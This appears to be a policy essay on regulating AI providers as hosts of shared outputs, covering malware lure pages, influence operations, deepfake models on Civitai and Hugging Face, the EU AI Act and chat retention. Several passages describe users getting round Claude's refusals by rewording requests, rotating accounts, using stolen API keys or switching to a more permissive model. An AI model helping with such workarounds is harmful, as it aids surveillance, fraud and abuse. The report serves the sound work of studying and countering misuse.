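A malware lure is easiest to stop inside the chat. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that block some of them. Refusals work best when a request's purpose is obvious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to draft price enquiries for goods with military uses, each of which looked like ordinary office work. Users can also get around a refusal by rewording the request. Claude refused to write a police surveillance report for a user in China, who then got it to draft guidance naming ten citizens for "control".

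Monitoring whole accounts lets the company see many requests together. Anthropic points out that a social network usually notices a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see people preparing it. Anthropic banned one account that was writing articles for about 70 fake local news sites, which had not yet built a real audience.

But one person can use many accounts, or use someone else's. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A French-speaking hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model, so the activity seemed to come from the keys' owners.

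Deciding whether to remove a shared page involves less guesswork about what the user wants than reviewing a private chat. An employee who reads installation instructions in a private chat may reasonably take them for a programmer's notes. If the same instructions appear on a public page that ads link to, and they include a command that downloads malware, there is little doubt about the user's intent.

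Other companies can act as well. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, payment companies and cloud services. A few of these firms serve a large share of the abusers. In one audit the paper cites, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 "nudify" websites, and Google handled sign-in for 53. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off.

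Most of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed punish the individuals who make, request or spread the images. To enforce these laws, police need to identify those individuals, and the AI company's account records may be the best way to do so.

### What a published page can teach the provider

Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. To learn what happened next, its investigators search other sites and rely on journalists and data from other companies. They know much more about a page on claude.ai, because Anthropic delivers that page to every visitor.

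People who report a page often know things that the company can't work out from the chat. Monitoring the tenant's conversation would not reveal that Anna Keller has no conviction. AdGuard knew how victims reached the fake Homebrew page because it had seen the ads.

A host can also count visits. For material on other sites, Anthropic estimates reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and starts with content confined to one community on one platform. It matched one Russian state-media post on Telegram to Claude's text and found about 2,000 views. The Homebrew artifact's own counter showed 21,000 visits, so Anthropic could see without outside research that the page deserved attention before a chat with three readers.

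The author is also easier to trace when the AI company hosts the output. To connect the 70 news sites, investigators had to show that they shared hosting and had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. For a shared chat, the company can look up which account shared it.

A good report can therefore be useful beyond the page it names. After the July attack with the fake Claude download page, for example, Anthropic could have refused to publish any other page with the same download address and sent the address to Microsoft, which sold the ads on Bing. The conversation that produced the page would also be a good test of whether Claude still helps with such requests.

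Anthropic already follows up on tips about material outside its own services. Research by All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led it to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led it to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. In both cases Anthropic banned the account and built detection for similar behavior. A duty to accept and answer reports would bring in tips from people with no contacts at an AI company.

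Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse such tips prevent. A company also can't learn from reports it doesn't read, and OpenAI left 19 of 20 test reports unanswered in 2025.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals mostly with the earlier stages. Under Article 50, companies whose systems generate synthetic media must mark it, for example with a watermark or a label in the file's metadata (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but amendments in 2026 gave generators already on the market a few extra months.

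Marking outputs as AI-generated would have done little against lures like the fake Atlas guide, which already named ChatGPT as a participant. A mark shows that a machine produced something but doesn't show that a criminal asked for it. Marks could be more useful on images. If a mark survives editing, another website could use it to recognize an AI-made image and alert the company whose model produced it.

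The Act also has rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

Bassini and Palumbo explain on Verfassungsblog that this risk management applies to the model before anyone builds it into a product. Much of the danger depends on the product. In their example, a developer can test and filter a model to stop it from encouraging self-harm, but only the app can warn the user or contact emergency services.

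The same gap exists on a share page. Claude recognized Moonlock's fake Apple support chat as a scam, but the testers could still share it. A safer model would not have fixed this, because the model doesn't control the link, the domain or what visitors see first.

Bassini and Palumbo accept that a developer may anticipate some of these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to do so, since each makes both the model and the app. But the Digital Services Act's duties on hosts address share pages much more directly.

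### Copies, and models without a host

Removing a shared output affects only the provider's own copy, not screenshots or archived pages. The 70 news sites never used Anthropic's hosting, so Anthropic had nothing to take down. It could only ban the account and pass the sites' addresses to others.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer, so its developer has no account to ban and no shared page to remove. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post a photograph of someone and ask others to make sexual images of them. It identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos posted over 41 days at the start of 2026. Using detection software, it estimated that about 42% of the fully synthetic images came from the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos from Wan, all of which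 are open-weight models. More than half of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

Notices to OpenAI or Anthropic would barely help these victims. The scale of hosted services is still a reason to regulate them. The 4chan board averaged about 590 items a day. Grok produced an estimated 270,000 sexualized images a day in its worst eleven days, though many of those were less explicit.

### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

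Someone still has to host the files of an open-weight model, so hosting duties can apply to the sites that distribute them. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, one of the largest of these sites for image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Most were *LoRAs*, small add-on files that adapt a general model to depict one person and can be made from as few as 20 photographs.

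The hosts' own rules had done little to prevent this. Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds, prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but still hosted almost 200 deepfake models in the sample. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. It enforced its rules on children more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse material.

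According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users organized to copy more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

The ban probably had a large effect on Civitai itself. In *Monet* (2026), Wang, Xu and Lin searched eight model-sharing sites and found only 935 models that openly offered images of real people. The two counts used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how large the drop was.

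Harmful models can remain available elsewhere after they disappear from the site that hosted them. Wang and colleagues found 997 that were no longer on Civitai but were still available through an archive site. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models 4chan users shared through one such archive had disappeared from their original site at least once. This doesn't mean that 63% of deleted models survive, because people have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone.

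Wang and colleagues also describe a mass "migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, but it looks more like copying. New harmful uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, and the archive lists only models that came from other sites.

Regulators could exploit the archive's dependence on other hosts. Many of its download links lead to Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to just 424 accounts. Most of the collections holding these files had no description, so a keyword search would miss them. Comparing the files' fingerprints would find exact copies, and Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share lists of these fingerprints.

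This would help celebrities more than private people. According to Cui and colleagues, a general model can now make a sexual video from one ordinary photograph, so an abuser doesn't need a model of the victim.

### Whether abuse just moves

Closing a whole site may also move abuse elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. They estimated how many posts each forum's deepfake section would have had without the two events, using a weighted mix of the forum's other pornography sections that had tracked the deepfake section beforehand. One forum's deepfake section then had about 737 more posts a week than expected, and the 4chan request board had about 3,294 more.

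The results show that posting continued, but they are weaker evidence that the Act or the closure caused the increase. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event. AI tools may also have been improving, which would increase deepfake posts but not posts in the other sections. 4chan had only nine comparison sections, so a result this extreme would occur by chance about one time in ten. The data end in September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to obey the 48-hour rule, so the study doesn't test removal duties.

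Strict hosting rules would hinder malware lures more than sexual deepfakes. A sexual deepfake harms its victim on any site, but a fake Claude download page works best on claude.ai, so attackers forced back to GitLab would lose much of their advantage.

Other kinds of misuse can move more easily to another provider. Anthropic describes a platform for virologists that used a competitor's more permissive model for biology requests Claude would refuse. Strict duties on three or four large companies could similarly push scam pages that don't imitate any particular company to other hosts. Requiring every provider to take and answer reports would limit this shift at little cost, and regulators could keep the expensive duties, such as round-the-clock review, for the largest providers.

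### How long to keep the chats

A company can trace a page to its author only if it still has the records. The virologists' platform reached Claude partly through a service with *zero data retention*, which means nobody stores the conversations. Anthropic's investigation began when a classifier blocked one request as it came in. Anthropic now argues that it can't safely offer advanced biology help unless it keeps some data to identify misuse. Records can also protect honest customers, such as a company that needs to prove a thief used its API key.

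Storing chats to catch misuse puts other users at risk. People tell chatbots about illnesses and divorces, and hackers may steal the records or governments may demand them. Anthropic's report describes state agencies that used Claude to profile dissidents, and such agencies would surely want the dissidents' chats too. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as a specific purpose requires. Possible future misuse is too vague a purpose to justify keeping every conversation for years.

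Sharing allows a narrower rule. The provider could keep the published page, the time it was published and the identity of the account while the page is online and for perhaps three months afterwards. It could delete private chats, including the rest of the shared conversation, on its normal schedule unless someone reports the page.

Hosting duties would cover the malware pages but not text that users publish elsewhere. Anthropic could match a post on Sputnik Africa's X account to Claude's exact words only because it still had those words. A company could store a short fingerprint of each answer and delete the answer itself, but anyone who changed a few words before posting would avoid a match.
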